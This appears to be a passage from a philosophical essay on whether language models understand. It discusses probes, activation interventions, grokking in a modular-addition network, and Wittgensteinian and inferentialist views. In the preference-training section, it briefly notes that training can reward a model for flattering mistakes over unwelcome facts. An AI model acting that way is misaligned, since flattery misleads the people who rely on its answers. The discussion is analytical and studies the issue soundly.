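Here **x** is the list of activations, and training the probe means finding the weights **w** and the constant *b*. As an invented example, suppose a layer has two units and training gives the weights 3 and −1 and the constant −2. Activations of 2 and 1 give a score of 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, which is above zero, so the probe's output is "French". Activations of 0 and 1 give −3, so the output is "English".

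The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board, and it learnt to produce legal moves almost every time. When they used simple probes to find whether each square was black, white or empty, the probes did badly, but more complicated probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Neel Nanda and his colleagues later used simple probes to find whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and recovered nearly the whole board. The first simple probes had failed because the researchers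 were looking for the colour of each disc instead of whose it was, so a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing.

A probe's success can also mislead. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that the activations might contain only a record of the moves. A complex probe could learn the rules during its own training and use that record to compute the state of the board, even if the language model never did. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt. If somebody else can follow the clues, that doesn't show that I can, because they may be cleverer than me, but if a child can follow them, I surely can. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes.

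A newer method lacks this safeguard. Goldstein and Levinstein describe *activation oracles*, which Karvonen and colleagues presented in 2026. These are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They generalised well beyond their training data and could reveal unwanted tendencies that further training had introduced into a model. This would be very useful for checking models for faults. But an oracle can make inferences of its own, and its answers may partly reflect them.

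A probe can also detect a feature that only correlates with the one researchers are looking for. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, with 72 to 97 per cent accuracy. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently detected a feature that the true statements in the original sets happened to share.

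### Changing the activity

A model's activations can carry information that the model doesn't use, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed but forcing the needle down won't slow the car. Researchers test whether a model uses this information by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. After "I ate these", for example, a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If the model uses the activations that seem to mark "these" as plural, editing them to singular should make "apple" more likely.

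Li and his colleagues edited the Othello model's activations as if a disc had changed colour, and the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li explained the experiment with a story about a crow. You and a friend play Othello by a window, calling out your moves, and a crow that can hear you but can't see the board starts to call out legal moves. You find two sorts of seed on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the game. You move some of the seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in your new arrangement. Finding the seeds is like probing the model. Before you moved the seeds, they might have been a copy of the board that the crow didn't use to choose its calls.

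Representationalists think understanding is an inner state that *causes* what people say and do, so for them intervention is better evidence than probing. We seldom have evidence from intervention about each other.

### A network that learnt to add

The most complete account of what happens inside a network is of one much smaller than any chatbot. In 2023 Nanda and his colleagues trained it to add *modulo* 113, which means adding on a circle of 113 numbers, as we add hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, or about 3,800, for training and kept the rest as a test.

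In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a network that was trained on some sums and tested on others. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this *grokking*. Nanda's networks grokked only when the training procedure also penalised large weights, which counted against storing thousands of separate answers.

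The method the network ended up with works like this:

1. It places each number on a circle, so that *a* is a turn of *a* steps out of 113. It represents the turn by a cosine and a sine, which give the point's horizontal and vertical position.
2. It combines the turns for *a* and *b* using two formulas from school trigonometry. Writing *θ* for the angle of one step:

   cos *θ*(*a* + *b*) = cos *θa* cos *θb* − sin *θa* sin *θb*

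   sin *θ*(*a* + *b*) = sin *θa* cos *θb* + cos *θa* sin *θb*

3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos *θ*(*a* + *b* − *c*). This is highest when a turn of *c* steps ends at the same place as a turn of *a* steps followed by one of *b* steps.

The network never has to subtract 113, because a turn of 126 steps on this circle ends at 13 anyway. But 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13, since a cosine is nearly flat at its peak. The network gets round this by using several circles at once, on which each step is a different size. A larger step separates 13 from 14 but gives high scores to some numbers further away. The network adds up the scores from five circles, and only the right answer does well on all of them. We can see how this works with two circles, one with a step of 1/113 of a turn and one with a step of 20/113. (These sizes are invented for illustration.)

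| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Small step | Large step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

With only two circles, 19 is still uncomfortably close, which is why it helps to have more.

To check that the network worked this way, the researchers removed parts of it at different stages of training. Removing the parts that did the trigonometry showed how well the network could do from memory, and removing everything except those parts showed how well the trigonometry did alone. They found that the general method had developed gradually while the network still relied on its stored answers. Accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only as training removed those answers.

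Suppose we keep one copy of the network from the early stage and another from the end. Both get all 3,800 training sums right, but they work differently inside, and their answers differ on the other 8,900 or so. A representationalist said the same might be true of two pupils who have agreed on every sum so far, one of whom will write 1004 after 1000. Someone who examined the two copies could predict which would fail on the other sums.

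A behaviourist can rightly reply that answering new sums is behaviour too, so the copies never had the same dispositions. The period in between is more awkward for a behaviourist, because the network already had much of the general method but still got many new sums wrong. Ryle's followers could say that the stored answers masked an ability, but the researchers discovered this by switching off parts of the network, not by setting it more sums.

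The example also provides a version of Block's machine that somebody could build. A table of all 12,769 sums would fit in a thin booklet and give the same answer as the finished network to almost every question. If Block is right, the network may be adding, but the booklet certainly isn't. A behaviourist has to treat them alike. Ryle might readily do so, saying that neither understands addition because neither can count apples or notice a classmate's mistake.

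### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds of it in language models.

*Conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. A model has to represent far more concepts than a layer has units, so each unit helps represent many concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network to redescribe the layer's activations using many more units, only a few of which can be active at a time. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a pattern, or *feature*, for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active when the bridge was mentioned in various languages or shown in a picture, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical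 form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu (2026) warns in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that forcing a feature beyond its normal range doesn't by itself show how the model recognises the bridge, so any account of that has to rest on the other evidence.

A model has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects concepts in the way the facts connect them. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and his colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. In the text it then generated, someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had stored each sentence about the tower separately, changing one should not have affected the others. Beckmann and Queloz think the Othello model also has this kind of understanding, because it updates its representation of the board as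 the discs change colour.

*Principled* understanding connects many facts under one rule. Their main example is the network that adds modulo 113, which they think meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. This seems generous, because although the network's method explains why its answers are right, the network can't use that method to explain anything to anyone.

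Researchers can also trace some of these processes in larger models. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When it composed verse, features for possible rhyme words became active before it wrote the line leading up to them. It also used many of the same features in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model from GPT-4o, so these findings don't explain what went wrong with the ABAB poem, but this kind of evidence could explain it.

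### Parallel mechanisms

The Anthropic team found that a version of Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 in several ways at once, where we would expect a person to use only one. One process estimated that the total was about 92, another calculated that it ended in 5, and a third that it ended in 95. Together they gave 95. When the same model completed the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" triggered a process that made all sports more likely answers, and the name triggered another that made basketball more likely.

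Beckmann and Queloz describe what a language model learns as a "motley mix" of general procedures, rough rules of thumb and memorised passages, which run side by side with little to coordinate them. The mix arises because training puts little limit on how many procedures a model can acquire. Even the Othello model seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because rules of thumb are good enough when few squares are left. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues partly separated these components by removing the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived.

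A model's procedures can interfere with one another. For example, models accept the argument "All apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" more readily than an equally valid argument that concludes, from implausible premises, that some apples are institutions. Researchers found a process that responded correctly to the form of such arguments, but other processes responded to how plausible the sentences were and often overrode the first.

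People also rely on shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think we can notice when we are doing so, override the shortcut, and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. They conclude that success across many questions gives us less reason to trust a model than to trust a person, since it doesn't show whether a principle or many shortcuts produced the answers. Their evidence comes mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier, and much of it concerns single answers. A newer model that writes out its working has at least a chance to correct a shortcut before it answers.

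The case of the pupil who heard 12 whispered just before he could work it out raised the question of what produced his answer. In a language model, a researcher can switch off one process and check whether the answer changes, but this won't always help. If the answer stays the same, the process may have made no difference, or another may have produced the same answer without it. And if both processes contributed, as with 36 and 59, the best we can say may be that the model partly worked it out.

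### Whether language models are lookup tables

Block's list of replies for an hour's conversation is far too long for any language model to contain. Those who compare language models to lookup tables usually mean something looser. In 2021 Emily Bender and her colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training text. Yetman thinks this could just mean that models produce words in likely combinations, which everyone accepts, or it could mean that they draw at random on a table of memorised patterns.

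Yetman argues that a table gives back only what somebody has put into it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12. We can therefore test whether a model is only a table by giving it cases that weren't in its training text. Li's team trained another copy of the Othello model on games with a quarter of the possible lines of play removed, then tested it on the full range. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

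In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty examples, all from one part of the spectrum, that matched the names of colours with the codes computers use for them. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they paired names and codes at random. GPT-3 might have seen the real codes in its training text, so they also shifted all the codes together, which made every pairing wrong but kept the relations between colours. GPT-3 scored 36 per cent on this version. That isn't a high score, but a memorised list of the real codes would not have helped with the shifted ones.

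A defender of the table can say that it is fuzzy, meaning that it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. An English–French table that has "kitten" but not "kitty" could match the two words by the pairs of letters they share and give *chaton* for both. Yetman replies that sorting words by their features already involves representing those features. That is a fair point about the word "represent", but it makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds, because the fuzzy table represents pairs of letters, which is no reason to say it knows anything about cats. Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent and whether they understand.

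Yetman also does not think that success in new cases proves there is a representation behind it. Suppose Maha is driving home by her usual route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she arrives home with them. She may have had a map in her head, but she may also have tried every road, or kept turning right out of habit, which happened to work in her town. We can't tell which from her arrival alone. Watching her on other days would help, because if she relied on turning right, she would get lost in a town where that didn't work. But to be sure how she finds her way, we would have to look at more than where she ends up.

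Language models seem to be partly lookup tables. They store and repeat some passages word for word, but they also do things that no lookup table of their training data could do.

### Knowing a rule that is written down nowhere

A network can add modulo 113 without containing the sentence "add the numbers and take away 113 if you can". Budding argues that it may still make sense to say such systems know things. She adapts the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 idea of a kind of knowledge that requires more than conforming to a rule but doesn't require the rule to be written inside the system.

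A program with "Paris is the capital of France" in its database has explicit knowledge. At the other extreme, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly conforms to the rule that cats have pointed ears. It also conforms to the rule that cats have slit pupils, and its answers may not show which rule, if either, it uses. Davies called knowledge *tacit* when no sentence states the rule but something in the system makes it follow that rule rather than another. If the network had tacit knowledge of the rule about ears, we could predict what it would do with a dog that had pointed ears.

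Davies didn't think neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can, and that experiments such as the one with the Eiffel Tower give preliminary evidence that some do. Her proposal also applies to the pupil whose schooling has trained him to go from each number to the next. Fodor's theory hardly applied to him unless he had a sentence about the series in his head. On Budding's account, he could have tacit knowledge of the rule as long as a single structure in him caused him to get the whole series right.

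### How far the attributions reach

Goldstein and Levinstein compare language models with five philosophical accounts of representation. These require, in turn, that a system's inner states carry information, cause its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of things in the world, and come about through some kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five requirements. This makes their case stronger than an argument from any one theory, although some requirements are easier to meet than others.

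Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it follows that a language model has a mind. To have beliefs and desires, they say, it would also need stable dispositions to act, so that the best explanation of what it writes is that it is pursuing some goal. They find the way models behave in games suggestive but not decisive. An interpretationist will feel that whether goals best explain a model's behaviour was the important question from the start. Agents that work for hours on one job would probably provide better evidence than games.

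Wu asks what else we can conclude about a system if we grant that it has a representation and uses it well. Suppose two systems have the same map of six places in a town and use it in the same way to find the shortest route between any two. Both then receive reports about which places are connected in another town. One makes a new map from the reports and the other can't, so a system can use a map well without being able to make one. Questions about the first town would not have revealed this difference, because both systems answer them in the same way.

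The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello experiment to show that language models build models of the world and to some extent understand it. Wu accepts that the network represents the board and uses what it represents, but points out that this doesn't tell us whether it could learn a second game from examples. It took both the network and its training procedure to learn Othello, and only the network is left after training. The difference between having a skill and being able to learn a new one is easy to overlook in people. A teacher who sees that a pupil has learnt to add two will expect him to pick up adding three, and she will usually be right.

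Beckmann and Queloz make a related distinction between *crystallised* understanding, which a model acquires in training, and *fluid* understanding, which would let it find a new principle for a new problem. A common test of fluid understanding is ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They report that models usually do poorly on it, though newer models do much better on the first version. Wu would add that we should be careful about attributing success to the model. In some successful entries, a program generated many possible rules, checked them against the examples and kept one that fitted, so the whole system found the rule, not necessarily the language model inside it.

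### What a state inside a model is about

All these arguments depend on the claim that some state in a model stands for a bridge, a board or a date, and the experiments can't establish that without a theory of content. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that activity in the language model Llama-2 lined up with the order of historical events, so that an event between two others produced activity between theirs. Williams points out that such a match could be a coincidence. The activity could also represent a pattern in the text, such as which names tend to occur together, that happens to follow the order of events, rather than the history itself.

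Intervention can show that a model uses a state, but not what the state means. When Li's team edited the state for a disc, the model's moves changed as they would if the state meant "this disc is black", but they would have changed in the same way if it meant only "a move that relies on this square is now allowed". The same problem arises in asking whether a frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things.

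Beckmann and Queloz mention one way out, which Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have defended. Training keeps the states that help a model give the right output, so it gives them functions, and a state that has a function can go wrong. But this does not explain why the addition network was mistaken at the early stage, when it gave the wrong answer to a new sum. Its training had rewarded it for 3,800 answers and did not cover the rest. "Add modulo 113" and "give these 3,800 answers" fit that training equally well, just as the pupil's exercises fitted two rules if they all stopped at 1000. The penalty on large weights did push the network towards the simpler rule, but that explains why the network changed, not why its earlier answers were mistakes. We call them mistakes because we know what the researchers wanted it to do.

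### Whether the mechanism is the understanding

A follower of Wittgenstein may object that none of these experiments could find understanding, because they look at parts. We say that the pupil understands the series, not that some of his brain cells do. Beckmann and Queloz can agree that the parts don't understand and still say that the network understands *because* it contains the circuit for addition, just as a doctor can say that a woman sees because her optic nerve is intact without thinking that the nerve sees.

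The objection does raise the question of whether the whole is the network, the chatbot that developers have built on it, or the chatbot with its tools and stored notes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation are mainly about the network and questions about action mainly about the chatbot. If understanding requires both representation and action, the thing that understands must include at least whatever does the acting.

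McDowell would raise a different objection, that researchers have described only what makes understanding possible. The booklet of 12,769 sums gives some reason to doubt this. Both the booklet and the trained network make it possible to get every sum right, so if the network's mechanism did no more than that, we would have no reason to say that one of them was adding and the other wasn't. Anyone who does say that must think that how an answer comes about is part of what makes it a case of adding. McDowell could agree and still distinguish what makes understanding possible from what understanding is, because "adding" already describes what something does in terms of reasons and correctness, and a list of activations doesn't. He could also deny that the network is adding at all.

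## Whether understanding requires a living body and a shared way of life

A passenger who hears a recorded announcement that the 10.15 to Leeds is cancelled learns the same thing she would learn from a human announcer, though nobody thinks the loudspeaker understands trains. McDowell holds that we can hear what people mean in what they say. We can also hear a meaning in words produced by something that understands nothing, so his view doesn't settle whether language models understand.

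The recording at least comes from a person who meant it. Suppose a pupil asks a model why a minus times a minus makes a plus. It gives him a clear explanation and, when he says he is still lost, a new example. Nobody wrote those sentences in advance. On McDowell's account of the two footballers, the answer either expresses understanding or only appears to, but the account doesn't settle which. That didn't matter for the footballers, because everyone knew what the difference was: Adam was in pain and Ben wasn't. With the model, people disagree about what the difference would be.

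Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, suggest that we can describe what happens with such systems without contrasting appearance and reality. That would be hard here, because we needed the contrast for the pupil who wrote down a whispered answer, and it would be odd to drop it just because the speaker is a machine.

McDowell doesn't seem to have written about language models. Others have applied his ideas to them, and more have applied Wittgenstein's, with opposite results.

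### If meaning is use

Wittgenstein said that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He compared speaking to playing games, and called activities such as giving orders and telling jokes *language-games*. His view of meaning suggests a simple argument that language models understand most words. To understand a word is to be able to use it correctly, and models use most words correctly.

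If a critic objects that the model has no inner experience of understanding, its defender can reply with another of Wittgenstein's examples. In it, everyone has a box, calls whatever is inside a "beetle", and can't look into anyone else's box. People might have different things in their boxes, or nothing, and still use the word in the same way. So "beetle" can't be the name of the thing in the box. Likewise, the defender says, "understanding" can't be the name of a private experience.

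The beetle argument may be right about what the word means, but it doesn't show that producing the right words is enough. In Wittgenstein's own example of a simple language-game, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings him one. Wittgenstein counted the bringing as part of the game. A model that only produces text could answer "Here you are" but couldn't bring the slab. This objection has weakened since developers connected models to tools. A model that finds last year's accounts when asked, and points out a mistake in them, has done something very like fetching the slab.

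Other critics deny that a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have these intentions. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, recalls a well-known comparison from 1982, in which a wave leaves marks on a beach that seem to spell out lines of Wordsworth. We may read the marks as a poem even though the sea didn't write one.

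The comparison is persuasive for a single poem, but if we wrote questions in the sand and the waves left sensible answers all afternoon, we would stop attributing the answers to chance. With models, we know part of the explanation is that they were trained to fit an enormous amount of human writing. People can still disagree about whether this gives the models' words a meaning of their own or one borrowed from the writers.

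### Inference and correction

Robert Brandom developed the idea of meaning as use into *inferentialism*, the view that the meaning of a sentence is its role in reasoning. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it saw something red wouldn't understand the sentence, because it wouldn't know that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green. On Brandom's view, a person who claims something takes on a commitment. Other people can ask for her reasons, and she may have to take the claim back.

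Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think this theory suits language models. People readily infer "I can buy a paperback priced at twenty dollars" from "I have twenty dollars", though a logician would want further premises, such as that a bookshop is within reach. Models learn to make such inferences from text, without programmed rules of logic. Inferentialists also explain many pointing words by their links to earlier words. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", the older model BERT connected "it" strongly with "that" and "pig", so the model could identify what "it" stood for without seeing a pig.

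Arai and Tsugawa find something like Brandom's social practice in the way developers train models on human preferences. A second network learns from people's rankings to give every answer a score, *r*. It puts the probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B at:

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is about 73 per cent, and if A scores 3, it is about 88 per cent. Developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Arai and Tsugawa treat a bad rating as a kind of penalty for saying the wrong thing, and conclude that truth, for a model, is what emerges from this exchange with people.

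But the scores record which answer raters liked. If they tend to prefer a flattering mistake to an unwelcome fact, training will reward the mistake. Brandom himself insisted on the difference between what people do and what it would be correct for them to do.

Arai and Tsugawa also point out that if somebody changed "Apples are red" to "Apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training text, the model would probably say so too. They describe the model's condition as "frictionless spinning in a void", a phrase they take from McDowell. The phrase is awkward for a defender of models because McDowell used it for a picture of thinking on which the world never constrains our beliefs, and he argued that such thinking wouldn't be about anything. Agreement among raters would not help, because they could all agree and still be wrong about the apples.

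The phrase fits today's models less well than it fits the text-only models Arai and Tsugawa had in mind. Developers now train many models on pictures too, and on tasks such as writing programs, where whether the program runs doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Denson gives a more general reason for doubting that models are cut off from things. He is replying to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who argues that a model builds *a* world of its own out of relations between words. Drawing on Davidson, Denson argues that everybody's words are about the same world, and that a model's words concern the same apples as ours. He may be right about the words, but that doesn't show that a model understands them, since a parrot can say "red", a word for the colour of real apples, without understanding it.

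Some inferentialists reach the opposite conclusion from Arai and Tsugawa. In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to one. The planets conform to Newton's laws without following them. He argues that a model likewise conforms to patterns of good reasoning but never commits itself to anything. A teacher who corrects a child treats him as answerable for what he said, whereas training only changes which words the model is likely to produce.

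Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for commitments in a short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He told the model to assume a research finding that conflicted with one of its premises. Its reply was coherent and discussed revising its view, but didn't clearly take back what it had said. One answer proves little, and plenty of people are no better at withdrawing a claim. Even a model that withdrew its claims plainly would not satisfy Sambrotta, who thinks that output alone can never show that a speaker follows a rule. He thinks a certain status among other speakers is also needed.

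### What a living being does

The strict reading of Wittgenstein is about the speaker's life rather than its status. In section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he wrote that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, hears, or is conscious or unconscious. A little later he asked his readers to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and then to look at a wriggling fly. We don't know how to begin attributing sensations to the stone, but the idea of pain suddenly seems to apply to the fly.

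Peter Hacker, an Oxford philosopher and a leading interpreter of Wittgenstein, made section 281 central to his 2003 book with the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett. They used it against scientists who say that the brain thinks or decides. In their view, it makes no sense to say this of a brain, because a brain doesn't behave like a human being. The same argument would apply to a neural network. Hacker's *Wittgenstein and the Autonomy of Humanistic Understanding* credits Wittgenstein with rejecting both behaviourism and dualism, and with describing how our uses of words are "integrated in behaviour". On this reading, a sentence expresses understanding because it is part of how a living creature behaves, alongside the creature's frowns, hesitations and attempts to get what it wants.

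The way children learn to talk makes this plausible. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a baby who reaches for something too far away. Its mother sees what it wants and fetches it. After a while the baby stretches out its hand *to her*, and the failed grab has become pointing. The baby wanted things before it could point to them or name them. A language model has no earlier wants from which its use of words could develop.

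McDowell's idea of second nature seems to support the strict reading too, because it concerns the upbringing of an animal. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, thinks that followers of Wittgenstein have relied too much on training to explain this upbringing, because training leaves out what the child does to get adults to attend to things with it. If he is right, a child's upbringing is less like a model's training than one might assume from the use of "training" for both.

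Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, uses two cakes to illustrate how Dreyfus and McDowell disagree about human reason. For Dreyfus, reason is like chocolate frosting on a plain cupcake of skills we share with other animals. For McDowell, it is like chocolate mixed into the batter, which changes the whole cake. A language model would then have reason without the bodily skills, like frosting with no cake under it. But Ward is describing how reason and bodily skill are related in humans, which leaves open whether reason can exist in another form.

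### A requirement, or the only case we know

Until recently, only human beings, with bodies and childhoods, could hold a conversation. So when Wittgenstein said that we talk of sensations only in connection with living human beings and things like them, he might have been stating a condition that any speaker must meet, or just describing the only speakers that existed at the time.

Wittgenstein's wording leaves some room, because he included whatever *behaves like* a living human being without saying how close the likeness has to be. His list in section 281 covers sensation and consciousness but doesn't mention understanding. He said something similar about thinking in section 360, where he denied that "a machine cannot think" is an empirical statement and said that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think. He therefore regarded the claim as a point about how we use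 the word "think".

How people use words can change, however. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century, people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. A strict reader can reply that such a change may only give a word a second meaning. For example, we say that a laptop is asleep without concluding that it might dream. To know whether "understands" has changed in this way, we have to ask what the body contributed in the cases the word originally described.

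The body matters a great deal for pain, which people show by wincing and groaning, but they show that they understand arithmetic mostly through what they write and say. Someone who is almost completely paralysed may communicate only by picking out letters with her eyes, yet if she produced a page of good proofs this way, nobody would doubt that she understood mathematics. The strict reader will say that we take her page as evidence of understanding because we know that she is a human being who grew up among others. That is true, but it makes her history more important than what her body can do now.

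McDowell thought this might be more than a fact about human beings. In *Mind and World*, he doubted whether we can make sense of a creature that was born able to respond to reasons. Language models don't test this, because a network starts out as random numbers and can't produce sensible text until developers have trained it. Someone who wants to rule models out has to explain why only an animal could undergo the right sort of change. Even philosophers in Brandom's tradition now disagree about this. Brandom distinguished *sentience*, the awareness that animals have, from *sapience*, the grasp of concepts, and many of his followers think that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites a 2026 article by the philosopher Ryan Simonelli, "Sapience without Sentience", which applies inferentialism to language models.

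### Machines that don't care

The American philosopher John Haugeland was more specific about what a machine might lack. He began a 1979 paper, "Understanding Natural Language", by saying that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". One of his examples was a fable by Aesop in which a snake bites a farmer's son, who dies, and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. The snake takes revenge on the farmer's animals. Eventually the farmer brings it sweets and proposes that they forget the past and be friends. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail.

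Haugeland thought that we could list the ways losing a child is like losing part of one's body and still miss the point of the fable. A reader gets the point because she knows what it is for a loss to matter to her. No program of 1979 could have said anything useful about the fable. A language model can now explain it very well, so if Haugeland's argument was that only a creature that cares could talk sensibly about such stories, that argument no longer holds. But he could still say that the model explains the moral without grasping it, as a person who had never been attached to anyone might.

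This is convincing about grief but less so about adding two, which a bored pupil can understand perfectly well. In later work, however, Haugeland argued that anyone who thinks about how things are must care at least about getting them right. A person whose calculation conflicts with her measurement will try to resolve the conflict. If a pupil didn't care whether he wrote 1002 or 1004, we might doubt that he was adding.

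Models do something similar when they run a program they have written, find that it fails and keep working until it passes. Haugeland might say that they do this because training rewarded it, and that nothing is at stake for them. But children also learn to check their sums because adults reward them for it. Some models now show a fair amount of caring about the answer, if that means how someone responds when something is wrong. But if caring also requires that things can go well or badly *for* the one who cares, we return to the question of whether it takes a living thing to care.

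### What a robot would change

Suppose engineers put a language model in charge of a robot that lives with a family for ten years. It cooks, learns the children's names, and once has to remake a cake after mistaking salt for sugar. It would meet Davidson's demand for a past among objects it shares with other speakers. Its word for hamburgers would be connected with hamburgers, as the robot reply to Searle required. It would also behave much like a human being, so section 281 would no longer clearly exclude it.

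The robot would still not be alive. It would go to its charger when its battery ran low, but a very simple machine can do that without caring what happens to it. Engineers could give it irreplaceable parts and train it to protect them. We would then have to decide whether it minded being damaged or only acted as if it did, which is the same kind of question we had about the model's understanding.

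The robot does help to separate having the right body and behaviour from having the right upbringing, which the strict reading treats as one condition. Imagine that the engineers copy all of its numbers into a new robot on the day it leaves the factory. The copy has an identical body and talks and cooks just as the old one does, but it has never met anyone. If understanding depends on body and behaviour, both robots understand or neither does, but if it depends on upbringing, only the old one can. Wittgenstein's remark about what behaves like a human being suggests the first answer. McDowell's emphasis on upbringing suggests the second, though McDowell could say that the copy inherits the results of an upbringing along with everything else.

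### Taking part without understanding

A third group of writers thinks that models can take part in our language practices without understanding anything. Durt and Krämer, who introduced a collection of papers on the subject in 2025, point out that people can have a meaningful exchange when they understand its topic differently, and suggest that this may be possible even when some participants don't understand it at all. In his own paper, Durt argues that models work on numerical relations between pieces of text, while meaning depends on a wider context that includes our experience of life. A model's text makes sense to readers because they supply that context.

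Durt and Krämer argue that a system can produce meaningful text without understanding, because different means can achieve the same end. This shows at most that a model might not understand. The same premise could support the view that models understand by different means from ours, as Block's Martians did. Their collection also includes a study by Hadi Asghari and Filip Biały, who tested seven models on theories of justice. One showed a sophisticated grasp of the theories and could apply them to new cases, while others gave confused or generic answers. All seven were taking part in a discussion of justice, so we need another term for what the best one did better, and if a student had done it we would call it understanding.

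Mitchell, a computer scientist, discusses the idea that models are "cultural technologies", and remarks that "knowing" and "understanding" aren't suitable words for libraries. That is true, but a reader can ask a model, and not a library, to explain a passage again more simply.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers a more developed version of the third position. He argues that in any exchange with a language model, only the human side decides whether an answer is correct, only human beings are accountable for it, and the answer counts for something only if people take it up. If a pharmacist relies on a model's wrong figure for a dose, we hold the pharmacist responsible, or perhaps the developers. Fenoglio thinks neither a body nor greater ability would change this. In his view, taking on a commitment means having a position among people who can challenge and penalise one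 another, and he says outright that no behavioural evidence could show that a system has such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions might give it one.

This may be a good account of responsibility, but people often have responsibility without understanding, or the reverse. A man who signs a contract without reading it is bound by terms he doesn't understand. In many places the law used to prevent slaves from testifying or making contracts, though they understood what other people were saying about them. Fenoglio would distinguish legal standing from the more basic standing that comes from asking for and giving reasons. But even if everyone in a village refused to listen to a woman's reasons, she would still understand theirs.

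The philosopher Meredith Williams, whom Bakhurst discusses, says that a small child's first words count as judgements or requests only by a "courtesy" that competent speakers extend to the child. People extend a similar courtesy to chatbots. We assume that the child will eventually use the words for itself and no longer need the courtesy. To find out whether a model has reached that point, we have to look at what it can do, because people's willingness to extend the courtesy doesn't answer the question.

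### Whose words they are

McDowell holds that words express understanding only when somebody uses them to express it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" has said something. Sambrotta considers three accounts of who, if anyone, has made the claim. The model might be speaking for somebody else, as a spokesman does. This could be true of a bank's chatbot when it quotes the bank's charges, but in most conversations nobody has decided what the model should say. The model might be speaking for itself in the limited way that a small child does. Or we might be treating it as a speaker in a game of make-believe, as we do with a puppet. Sambrotta is closest to the last account, and calls the model's claims "degenerate speech acts".

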